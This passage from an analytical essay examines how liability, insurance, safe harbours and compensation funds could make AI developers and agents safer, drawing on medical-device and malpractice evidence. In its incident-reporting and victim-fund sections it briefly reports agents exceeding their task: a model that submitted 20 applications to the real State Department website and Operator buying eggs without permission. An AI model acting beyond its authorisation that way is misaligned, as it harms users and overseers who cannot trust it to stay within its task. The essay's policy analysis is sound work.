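Courts also make mistakes about how much care is enough. In the worked example, suppose a court wrongly expects the developer to spend $10 million. The developer would save money by spending $4 million and paying for accidents, at an expected total of $8 million. This mistake would also give the developer a reason to pay for the unseen training, because it would now expect to pay for every accident. If the court instead required no spending, because no other company took the precaution, the developer would spend nothing and the chance of an accident would rise to 10 per cent.

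Uncertainty about what a jury will decide tends to make companies too cautious. If a developer that spent $4 million still faced a 30 per cent chance that a jury would call it careless, its expected damages would be $1.2 million. It would have reason to spend $500,000 on paperwork that removed this risk, even if the paperwork prevented no accidents.

Under strict liability, courts don't have to decide whether a developer took reasonable care, but they can still misjudge causation and damages. For example, some patients on blood thinners bleed even when they receive the right dose. If courts wrongly blamed a dosing system for those injuries and made its developer pay, the developer might spend too much on precautions or stop selling to hospitals. Shavell finds that the same mistake does less harm under negligence, because a developer that takes reasonable care isn't liable whether or not its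 system caused the injury.

It is unclear which rule makes lawsuits cheaper overall. Strict liability probably leads to more claims, since victims can sue careful companies as well as careless ones, but each claim should cost less because nobody has to argue about care. Shavell cites older estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. Determining whether liability improves safety enough to justify this cost requires empirical evidence, which the model doesn't provide.

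### Why text and action may deserve different rules

The objection about withheld benefits applies much more strongly to information than to action, because people can repeat information without using it up. A patient who learns that two drugs are dangerous together can tell a sister, who can tell her friends, and none of them pays the developer. Even the patient probably pays a flat monthly fee, however valuable the answer is. This is the economic side of Judge Sneed's worry in *Winter* that strict liability would deprive society of useful ideas.

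An action is usually worth most to the customer who buys it. Adjusting one patient's pump doesn't adjust anyone else's, so a hospital that wants the service has to pay for it. Suppose a pump agent creates $10 million of value and $3 million of expected harm, like the answers about medicine, but hospitals pay the developer $8 million. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm and still makes $5 million before its other costs, so it keeps selling the agent. It also has a reason to take precautions that reduce the $3 million of harm, even ones that no court could check.

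Readers can check an AI system's advice before acting on it. A doctor can reject a strange dose, and a patient can ask a pharmacist. Both the developer and the reader could therefore often have prevented the harm from bad advice, but much of the reader's care is impossible to observe. If developers had to pay for every injury that followed from bad advice, some readers would check less carefully, and a contributory negligence defence would cover only the obvious cases of reader carelessness. When an AI agent sets a drug pump itself, there is no reader whose checking the law needs to encourage. The most important unobserved care is then the developer's work in training the system, which is a good reason to hold the developer liable without proof of carelessness.

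These differences are tendencies, and some systems don't fit them. Strict liability could still discourage agents that repair security flaws in widely used software. A company that sells diagnoses to hospitals produces only text but may capture most of its value. A dose that a doctor accepts with one click gets so little review that it should be treated as an action here. Courts could reasonably start from the distinction between text and action, but when a case is hard to classify, they should consider who benefits and who could have caught the mistake.

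Developers can sometimes charge for reducing accidents. If a pump agent makes fewer mistakes than the nurses it replaces, the hospital pays less in damages and can afford to pay more for the agent. But the hospital has no financial reason to pay more for preventing harm it would not have had to compensate, such as injuries for which nobody would have sued.

### People who chose the agent and people who did not

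The injured person's relationship to the agent also matters. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, distinguishes between people who chose to rely on an agent and outsiders who did not. In one of his examples, a client uses an AI tool in place of a lawyer and is harmed by its mistakes. In another, a partly self-driving car hits a cyclist who didn't know AI was involved.

If the people who chose an agent understood its risks perfectly, its developer might not need to be liable to them. They would compare the price and the danger, buy from safer developers and use the agent carefully. Shavell reaches the same result for ordinary products. He also shows that if customers know how dangerous a type of product is on average but can't tell a safe company from a dangerous one, then without liability no company spends anything on safety, because it can't charge more for a safer product. If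 customers underestimate even the average danger, they also buy too much under a negligence rule, and only strict liability corrects the price.

The last situation seems closest to the market for agents, since even developers can't fully predict what their agents will do. Herbosch therefore favours making developers strictly liable to people who chose the agent, especially for complex systems such as self-driving cars, but reducing that liability if those people were careless. The more the developer has told them about an agent's limits, the more care they should have to take. This gives the developer a reason to explain those limits clearly and to build agents whose behaviour people can understand and check.

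This part of his argument is more convincing for an individual or a small clinic than for a large factory owner. A company with its own engineers can test an agent before buying it and negotiate over who pays for damaged machinery, so strict liability for that damage would mostly duplicate what a contract could do.

Outsiders can't do any of this. The cyclist didn't compare self-driving systems, and a patient under anaesthetic can't ask for a different pump agent, so leaving the loss with them would not make them more careful. Herbosch would let outsiders claim from both the developer, which would be strictly liable, and the deployer, which would be liable only for failing to take care. Courts would demand more care from the deployer as it learned more about the agent. In simple cases where it knew everything relevant, its liability would be close to strict.

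He would not excuse an agent simply because it performs better than people. A hospital might be careless if it used an outdated agent when a much better one was reasonably available, even if the old one made fewer mistakes than the hospital's doctors. Otherwise a developer would have little reason to improve an agent once it outperformed people.

Herbosch accepts that agents can benefit people who don't pay for them, and that full liability might therefore discourage useful ones. But reducing what developers owe would leave part of the loss with the cyclist. He suggests compulsory insurance or public subsidies to spread some of the cost across society. Ramakrishnan's criticism of subsidies applies here too, although it is less serious for a pump agent, which has one job and a paying customer, than for a chatbot that can answer almost any question.

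Herbosch's distinction doesn't fully match the one between text and action. In a third example, an AI system misreads a scan and the doctor using it doesn't notice. The system produced only information, but the patient is an outsider who never saw it and could not have questioned it. Herbosch's approach would make the developer strictly liable to the patient. The argument from filtering supports a negligence claim against the developer instead, because the doctor had a chance to catch the mistake and is already liable for carelessly missing it. Negligence is the better rule if the doctor could have caught the error. If the system detects patterns in scans that no doctor can see, the doctor's review protects the patient very little, and there is much less reason to treat the output as mere information.

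## When the harm is larger than the developer can pay

Shavell's basic model assumes a developer can pay for all the harm it causes. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court would award. Shavell showed in a 1986 article that such a defendant takes too little care, because it won't have to pay for all of the harm.

Suppose the developer whose agent could cause $100 million of harm has only $20 million to lose, apart from its safety budget. After an accident it pays $20 million and closes, and the victims never receive the other $80 million. The table shows the developer's costs under strict liability, in millions of dollars.

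| Safety spending | Chance of an accident | Expected payments to victims | Total cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 2% | 0.4 | 10.4 |

Although the developer is liable for every accident, it spends nothing on precautions. They would cost $4 million and prevent $6 million of expected harm, but they would save the developer only $1.2 million.

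Under strict liability, the precautions pay for themselves only if the developer has about $67 million to lose. Under negligence, $40 million is enough, because a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing for accidents and so avoids the whole 10 per cent risk of liability. A developer with $50 million would therefore take the precautions under negligence but not under strict liability, and one with only $20 million would skip them under either rule. Negligence thus has an advantage for mid-sized companies, at least for precautions that a court can see.

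The largest AI developers could easily pay $100 million in damages, but they couldn't cover a disaster that costs hundreds of billions, because a company can't lose more than it is worth.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, after several families sued it over the deaths of teenagers. It had between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

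Lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's financial trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It also cites figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration, which show that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August. A company in that position has little financial reason to pay for safety work that would prevent lawsuits three years later, because it may no longer exist by then.

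The company had settled five cases, including Garcia's, early in 2026. Families with open claims are in a worse position. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company, and people with injury claims usually become unsecured creditors. They share what is left after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid.

Character.ai's bankruptcy sale may not leave much money to pay claims. The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million, and that Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence and certain other assets. Only $24.7 million of the winning bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two deals would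 therefore bring in about $45 million at most, which is less than the company owed when it filed for bankruptcy.

The families probably can't pursue the new owner either. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes to sell the assets free and clear of all claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed in November also requires a court to find, before the sale closes, that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions". There is precedent for this in *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003), where the federal appeals court that covers Delaware let American Airlines buy TWA's assets free of discrimination claims by TWA's flight attendants.

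The judge was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early filings about how the company would treat the lawsuits, and the announcement of the sale doesn't mention them. If the judge approves the proposed terms, the app will continue operating under a new owner while the families claim against whatever money remains in the old company.

A family's best hope may be another defendant that can pay, such as Google. Google made a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI in 2024 and rehired its founders (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Under *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), a bankruptcy plan generally can't release claims against a company that isn't bankrupt unless the claimants agree.

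### Parent companies and investors

Garcia's case against Google depended on what Google had allegedly done for the app. Investing in a company does not normally make a shareholder liable for more than it put in, and parent companies have much the same protection. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a parent isn't liable merely because it owns and controls a subsidiary. It is liable if it ran the polluting plant itself, or if it misused the subsidiary so badly that a court disregards the legal separation between them. A large company could therefore put a risky agent in a subsidiary with $20 million and protect the rest of its money from claims over harm the agent causes.

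In 1991, the American law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders should pay whatever part of a tort judgment their company can't, in proportion to their holdings. If a developer were $80 million short, an investor with a quarter of its shares would owe $20 million. Investors facing that risk would want to see the developer's safety tests before they invested.

Collecting from thousands of small shareholders would be slow and expensive, and most of them have no influence over safety. Extending liability only to parent companies and to investors with a large stake or a board seat looks more practical. This would discourage some investment in small developers, but part of that investment exists only because people outside the company bear the risk.

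### Compulsory insurance

Legislators could instead require the developer to hold $100 million of liability insurance before it releases the agent. Victims would then collect in full, but the developer's incentive to take precautions would depend on how the insurer sets the premium. An insurer that just breaks even would charge $10 million if the developer took no precautions and $4 million if it spent $4 million on them. The developer's total cost would be $8 million with the precautions and $10 million without, so it would take them. If the insurer can't tell whether a developer has taken precautions and charges every developer the same premium, the developer saves $4 million by skipping them.

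Unlike courts, insurers can inspect a company before anyone is hurt and refuse cover until it hands over its test results. They would still struggle to judge the $1 million of careful training that a court couldn't see.

AI agents are also hard to insure because many losses can occur at once. House fires in different cities are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict roughly how many it will pay for each year. But if 1,000 hospitals run the same model, one faulty update can lead to 1,000 claims overnight.

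### What insurers sold in 2026

Many insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the US industry, has offered optional clauses that exclude injuries arising from generative AI from general liability coverage. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion covering almost any use of AI for some of its professional and directors' policies. Verisk defines generative AI by its ability to create content, including text and code, so its exclusion could apply to an agent that runs a pump by writing commands. A hospital with such a clause may have no cover for the overdose, making it more likely to be judgment-proof too.

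Specialist insurance policies fill part of the gap. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018 and prices the cover partly on tests of how often a model errs. Armilla, a Canadian company, arranges cover through the Lloyd's market that pays out if a system's performance falls far below the level measured at the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) insures AI agents and offers audits against its own safety standard.

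In part of the market, insurers base premiums on measured safety, but mainly for common failures. A few thousand test conversations can show how often a chatbot misstates a refund policy. To be 95 per cent confident that an AI agent controlling a drug pump gives a fatal overdose less than once in 100,000 dose changes, an insurer would need about 300,000 realistic trials without a fatal overdose. Insurers have no comparable trial for an agent that might break out of a test environment.

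### A shared insurer and the nuclear model

Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose that the leading AI companies set up a jointly owned insurer to enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pay for shared safety research. They complain that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation. Kvist and Dattani co-founded AIUC, so they have a commercial interest in insurance as a solution.

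The proposal makes good use of what competitors know. If five equal members shared a $1 billion loss, each would pay $200 million, so each would have a strong reason to find out what the other four are doing. But the company that caused the accident would bear only a fifth of the loss, and five companies that all want to release models quickly might agree on lenient standards.

US nuclear plants already share losses under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor in instalments. That provides roughly $16 billion, and the Act caps the industry's liability there. Congress has promised only to consider further help for victims.

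A legal cap on liability can create the judgment-proof problem even for a developer that could pay. If Congress limited a rich AI developer's liability to $20 million, the developer would face the same choices as the one in the table and would also skip the precautions. Nuclear operators still have strong reasons to be careful under a cap, because an accident can destroy a plant worth billions and a federal regulator decides whether they may run it. An AI developer can usually withdraw a failed model and release another. Copying the nuclear industry's shared fund without comparable regulation would protect victims up to the cap but weaken developers' incentive to prevent harm above it.

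### Punitive damages for a warning accident

No fund or insurer could cover the worst disasters feared from AI. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes that courts make developers pay for such risks earlier, through punitive damages, when a smaller accident reveals them. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, normally only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would not require such conduct when an accident exposes an uninsurable risk, meaning a risk of harm too large for any developer or insurer to cover.

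Suppose the release of an agent creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that costs $500 billion more than the developer could pay. The expected unpaid harm is $50 million. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that the same flaw causes a minor accident first, in which the agent shuts down an electricity substation and does $2 million of harm. The punitive award after the minor accident would be

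**$50 million ÷ 0.05 = $1 billion**

Before release, the developer would expect to pay 5 per cent of $1 billion, or $50 million, which matches the harm it would otherwise ignore. Weil would also adjust the award based on how much precautions against the small accident would reduce the risk of the large one. If an agent books the wrong flight, for example, its developer shouldn't pay for a possible catastrophe, because preventing booking errors would do little to prevent one.

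The theory is sound, but the size of the award is a serious problem. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by far more than a factor of ten, and a tenfold error would change the award from $1 billion to $100 million or $10 billion. Weil's award would also be 500 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional. A statute could give developers fair warning of how courts would calculate the award, but it wouldn't necessarily persuade judges that the award was proportionate.

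The proposal doesn't solve the problem of a developer with only $20 million, since a court can't collect $1 billion from it. The proposal would have to be combined with compulsory insurance, and insurers would have to agree to cover punitive damages, which some states forbid them to do. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide a minor accident.

### The RISE Act

Safe harbours reduce what developers might owe if they do something useful in return. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would give developers immunity for errors made by AI systems that licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers or engineers, use in their work. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card (a summary of what the model can do and how it fails) and key design specifications. It would lose the immunity if it acted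 recklessly or fraudulently. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025) adds that the Act would override differing state rules and would not affect uses such as self-driving cars.

The disclosure would have some value. A doctor who knows that a dosing model often errs for patients with kidney disease can check those doses more carefully. The bill also requires developers to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding a significant new failure, a clearer post-sale duty than most states impose.

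Immunity would leave pressure from customers as nearly the only financial reason for the developer to fix the error it had just disclosed. It could also shift the loss to someone less able to pay. Many US doctors carry $1 million of malpractice cover per claim, so a patient with $5 million of losses could be worse off unless the hospital was liable too. Lummis says that professionals are ultimately responsible for the decisions they make. That is a reasonable basis for immunity when a doctor has time to judge a recommendation, but a poor one when the agent changes the dose itself while the doctor is with another patient. Congress should explicitly exclude those cases from immunity.

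### Relief for companies that report incidents

The Super Intelligence Force has called for a similar bargain, in which companies would report incidents and regulators would be lenient for twelve months. Emergent, relying on an unnamed administration official, reports that officials at the Force's November meeting said existing standards for regulatory action may be outdated and may discourage companies from sharing what they know. Their advice doesn't change the law, and each agency would have to decide what to forgive.

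Eastland notes that the task force's October warning about late reports followed Anthropic's disclosure of a breach. Anthropic had also told the government about a model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a visa form but found the real State Department website instead. The model submitted 20 incomplete applications, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

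Those applications hurt nobody, so there was probably no claim for damages that could deter the next one. Waiving a regulatory penalty in such a case gives up little, and other developers can learn from the report. Existing reporting rules also miss important events. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials did not think even the Hugging Face intrusion met the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

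Aviation has used a similar bargain since the 1970s. A US pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the offer excludes accidents and crimes. The task force should keep the same limits. If an agency forgave a developer for an intrusion that had already harmed another company, it would give up deterrence for a report that the victim could often make itself.

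Developers may worry less about regulators than about an injured person's lawyer using their incident report in court, and relief from regulators doesn't prevent that. For air crashes, Congress has barred the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions from damages suits, but lawyers can still use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI incidents would encourage developers to report candidly while leaving injured people free to sue.

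### Liability, insurance and victim funds compared

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025), the ARI report on AI agents, compares liability with conditional immunity and no-fault funds. It sets catastrophes aside and mentions insurance only briefly, but its main points are easy to test on the example of the developer with $20 million to lose.

| Policy | What the developer spends on precautions | What victims collect after a $100 million accident |
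|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | Nothing | $20 million |
| Compulsory insurance, with premiums based on precautions | $4 million | $100 million |
| Compulsory insurance at a flat premium | Nothing | $100 million |
| No-fault fund with flat contributions | Nothing | Whatever the fund's payment schedule allows |
| Strict liability, with optional immunity for taking the $4 million precautions | Nothing | $20 million |

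The last row supports Haykel's worry that developers short of cash will ignore a voluntary scheme. Immunity is worth only $2 million to this developer, because that is all it expects to pay without immunity. A rich developer would accept the scheme, since strict liability would cost it a total of $8 million, but its victims would then collect nothing. Haykel describes a better version, in which immunity applies only to claims by the customers who chose the agent, and outsiders can still sue.

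Compensation funds suit losses that are too small for a lawsuit. In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 with a *Washington Post* reporter's money and without permission, a loss too small for anyone to hire a lawyer over. Haykel suggests a pilot fund for unauthorised purchases above a minimum amount, where the harm is easy to define. He warns that there is too little accident data to set contributions for broader funds. The safest companies may also leave a voluntary fund to avoid subsidising the others.

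Haykel's most useful model for larger accidents is the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays victims when the company responsible can't or won't, and then tries to recover the money from that company. A similar AI fund would compensate an injured patient quickly and keep the developer liable. But it could recover only $20 million from the developer in the example, so it would also need compulsory insurance. Until insurers can measure the risk well enough to set premiums, a regulator would have to decide which precautions the developer must take.

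## What earlier changes in liability did to safety and innovation

Economists have studied how companies and doctors responded when their risk of being sued rose or fell. The best studies compare a group affected by a legal change with a similar unaffected group, before and after the change. If the gap between the groups widens when the law changes, liability is the likely cause. Most of this research is about medicine, where researchers can measure responses using patents, product approvals and hospital records.

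### Lawsuits over jaw implants

In the 1980s an American company called Vitek was the leading maker of artificial jaw joints. Its implants began to break up inside patients, and in June 1990 it filed for bankruptcy, facing many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from the product in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

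DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same after patients sued over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. The lawsuits did not involve heart valves or pacemakers, but the makers of those devices needed the same materials.

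*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) measured how this affected new medical devices. The study used 46,645 US medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 to compare technical categories made up mostly of implants with all the others. It excluded jaw and breast implants, whose makers had other reasons to stop inventing. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices.

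Several checks suggest that the loss of suppliers was an important cause. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. American firms' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which could more easily buy polymers outside the United States. Implant operations did not decline relative to other procedures, so a collapse in demand is an unlikely explanation.

Polymer research didn't suffer, even at DuPont, because implants were a tiny part of the market for these materials. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. That figure is much less reliable than the estimate of the fall in patenting, since it uses hospital data from two decades later and doesn't fully count the injuries those devices might have caused.

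Congress responded with the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. It protects suppliers of materials and parts from claims over an implant unless they also made or sold the implant, or their material failed to meet the agreed specifications. It also lets them ask a court to dismiss a claim early, which mattered because they mostly feared legal fees. In his *Statement on Signing the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, Clinton (1998) noted that courts had never held the suppliers liable.

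Implant patenting caught up with patenting for other devices within four or five years. The evidence that the Act caused this recovery is weaker than the evidence about the earlier decline, because device makers had also been finding new suppliers and offering them better indemnities.

### Is an AI model like a polymer?

A company that sells a general-purpose AI model is in some ways in DuPont's position. It supplies the same model to thousands of businesses, and a start-up that builds a pump agent on it may go bankrupt after the first serious accident, as Vitek did. Patients would then sue the model's developer, which could respond by refusing medical customers while still selling to everyone else. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen.

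But DuPont's polymer was only a material, and Vitek decided how to shape it and whether it was fit for a jaw. In an AI agent, the model works out the dose. A developer that hosts its model can also see how customers use it, fix a fault quickly or cut off a dangerous customer, whereas DuPont could do nothing about an implant already in someone's jaw. DuPont had told implant makers that its materials weren't made for medical use, while AI developers advertise their models for hospital work. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is closer to DuPont, because it can't see or control what people build with it.

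Developers also have more to lose by withdrawing their agents altogether, because agents are a large part of their business. This gives them a reason to make the agents safer instead. They are more likely to abandon narrow uses that earn little and could cause terrible injuries, which may include infusion pumps.

Congress shouldn't simply copy the 1998 Act for AI. The Act's exception for faulty materials would seldom help a patient harmed by a model, because a buyer can test a polymer against a specification, but nobody can write a full specification for how a model should behave in every hospital. The Act's early dismissal is worth copying for cases where the model plainly played no part, such as when the hospital's own software converted the pump's units wrongly.

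The Act also lets a court treat a supplier as the manufacturer if the supplier and the implant maker are under common ownership and the implant maker can't pay damages. A similar rule would stop a large AI company from using a poorly funded subsidiary to escape liability.

### When patients sue the manufacturer

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied lawsuits against the companies that made the devices. They followed 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020, of which 16 faced mass litigation, with about 215,000 claims in all. During the litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, a defendant was about 40 per cent less likely in any given year to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. For other firms in that category, the drop was about half as large.

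The slowdown didn't spread to the defendants' other products, and new applications recovered about two years after the cases ended. The result also held when Galasso and Luo used a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that shielded some devices from lawsuits, which makes it less likely that something else caused both the lawsuits and the slowdown.

The firms kept inventing during the litigation, and more of their patents dealt with safety. For devices introduced during or after the litigation, deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems that hospitals and manufacturers reported. This is encouraging but incomplete evidence that these devices were safer. Galasso and Luo couldn't calculate an injury rate because they didn't know how many patients had used each device.

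Industry insiders have said that some companies delay a safer design because lawyers could use it to show that the old one was defective. California lets juries in strict liability cases hear about later design changes, which could make a developer hesitate to fix a dosing error. Waiting would also be risky for the developer, because each further overdose could bring another claim.

Liability can also encourage research. A 1993 study by the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, cited by Galasso and Luo, compared large US manufacturers in the 1980s. Firms with higher liability insurance costs generally did more research. At average costs, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 per cent, but very high costs reduced it. The study can't fully separate cause and effect, because inventive firms may make riskier products and so pay more for insurance.

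In 2017, Galasso and Luo found that when states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims, patenting of medical devices fell. They argue that doctors who worry about lawsuits want equipment that prevents injuries, which gives manufacturers a reason to invent it.

These results are easier to reconcile when the liability is compared with what the company earns from the product. DuPont spent $40 million defending a product that had brought in a few thousand dollars, so it was better off leaving the market. A manufacturer that makes millions from a device can afford to improve it. Legislators who want developers to improve agents instead of withdrawing them should therefore put most of the liability on companies that earn substantial income from the agents' work.

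### Doctors and caps on damages

The largest body of evidence on whether liability makes people more careful comes from medical malpractice. Many US states have capped damages for pain and suffering, so researchers can check whether harm to patients increased afterwards.

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability risk and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link. For childbirth, nine studies found no link and seven found limited evidence of one.

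By contrast, *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found more preventable harm in hospitals in states that had adopted caps. Engstrom's *Big Data and Deterrence* (Jotwell, 2015) reports that an earlier version of the paper compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not, and found that a broad range of avoidable injuries rose by 10 to 15 per cent. Most of the extra injuries weren't fatal and they built up gradually, so studies that counted only deaths, or stopped soon after a reform, could easily have missed them. However, Zabinski and Black relied on hospital billing records, which leave out many injuries, and they accept that some other change in those five states might have caused the increase.

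*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the 2020 review, warns that combining studies of subtle legal reforms with studies of claims and insurance premiums may have biased the review towards finding no effect. It also notes that doctors often don't know how much legal risk they face, so they may not react when the law changes.

A newer review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), examined more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps generally reduced the use of health care without making patients' outcomes worse. A hospital association supported the research, and hospitals benefit from caps. But the review reports the contrary findings, including Zabinski and Black's, and acknowledges that an imprecise study can miss a real effect.

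Liability may still be useful even if caps do no harm, because a cap removes only part of the damages and malpractice law gives doctors a weak financial incentive to begin with. Most doctors have insurance, and their premiums rarely depend on their own record. Engstrom notes that only about 2 per cent of negligently injured patients sue and that one in six valid claims produces no payment. Fewer than 2 per cent of these patients therefore receive any money. In the earlier example of safety training that no court could see, the developer stopped paying for the training once victims could recover less than half their losses.

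A developer would probably react more strongly than a doctor to a change in liability. If one faulty model injures patients in 200 hospitals, lawyers can combine the claims, and the developer may have no insurance that covers them. Apart from the law, doctors also have professional and ethical reasons to be careful.

The standard of care that the law sets may matter more than the size of damage awards. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found signs that treatment improved when states began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards, but no sign that it got worse after states capped damages. Courtemanche and Garuccio add that the improvement came in areas where care had been poor. This is a reason to specify what tests and limits a careful developer of AI agents should use, rather than rely only on the threat of large awards.

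Liability can also lead to precautions that help nobody. US service members on active duty can't sue over treatment at military hospitals. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found that doctors ordered fewer diagnostic procedures for these patients and that inpatient spending was lower. For births, they found no effect on various measures of health. Approval prompts that nurses don't read would be a similar waste.

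### Replacing lawsuits with a fund

No-fault schemes test deterrence more severely because they can remove lawsuits altogether. In the 1970s, New Zealand and Quebec replaced injury claims over car accidents with public compensation. Engstrom reports that some researchers found a marked rise in road deaths after the change, while studies of US states with no-fault laws found no effect. The evidence remains mixed after nearly a dozen attempts to measure the effect.

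Differences between the schemes may explain some of the disagreement. US states generally kept lawsuits for serious injuries, so dangerous drivers still faced claims. Quebec abolished those claims and at first charged drivers the same premium for injury cover whatever their record. Careless drivers there lost two financial reasons to take care, much like a developer that pays a flat contribution to a fund.

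Vaccines are a closer comparison for AI developers, because a compensation fund replaced claims against manufacturers. After lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led several companies to stop making it, Congress created the fund in 1986 for injured children, financed it with a tax on each dose, and limited lawsuits against the manufacturers. The economist Amy Finkelstein studied this change together with two later policies that increased demand for vaccines. Galasso and Luo's paper on implants reports her finding that the three policies were associated with 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines. Her estimate doesn't separate the effect of limiting lawsuits from the effect of higher demand.

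It also measures research, not safety. The tax doesn't fall when a company makes a safer vaccine, so the fund gives manufacturers little reason to make one. However, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must license every vaccine before sale and can withdraw the licence. Most AI agents need no licence, so the objection to copying the nuclear industry's fund also applies to copying the vaccine fund.

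### Measuring the effect on AI developers

Before-and-after comparisons are barely possible for AI agents because California's ban on defendants blaming an AI system's autonomy is less than a year old and the EU's new product liability rules have yet to take effect. Some companies have changed their products after lawsuits. Character.AI, for instance, barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, about a year after Garcia sued. But regulators and journalists were also pressing the company, so the lawsuit's effect is unclear.

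Researchers would also need accident records, which hospitals and device makers have kept for decades. Public access to these records can affect whether patients sue. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let manufacturers of about 100 types of device send some accident reports to a non-public database, which grew to 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo's study of device lawsuits found that published reports made litigation more likely, while the hidden ones made no difference. A stricter liability rule may change very little if patients and their lawyers never learn that an AI agent has made the same mistake in other hospitals.

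AI products also change much faster than medical devices. A hip implant may stay on sale for years, but an AI developer can replace its main model several times in one year. The developer can't hold back every new version until seven years of litigation have ended, so the 40 per cent fall in new devices is a poor guide to what would happen to new models. But a developer can quickly forbid a risky use, much as DuPont stopped supplying materials for permanent implants.

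The new EU rules will let researchers compare agents sold in Europe with agents sold in the United States, but the comparison will be difficult because developers usually sell the same model in both places. If European law led a developer to make its agent safer, American patients would benefit too, and researchers comparing European and American patients could wrongly conclude that the law had no effect.

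## Clinical settings: from advice to a doctor to treatment by a machine

A hospital patient who gets ten times the right dose of a blood thinner has different legal claims depending on whether a doctor followed a model's advice or the model set the infusion pump itself, even though the injury is the same. US medical liability mostly assumes that a doctor stands between a product and the patient, and federal law on medical devices can block some claims against a device's maker.

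### While a doctor decides

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. A doctor has to treat patients as a competent doctor in the same specialty would, and both sides in a lawsuit usually call medical experts to establish what that requires. The same standard applies when the doctor uses an AI system. If the system recommends ten times the correct dose and the doctor accepts it without checking, the doctor is liable if a competent colleague would have questioned it.

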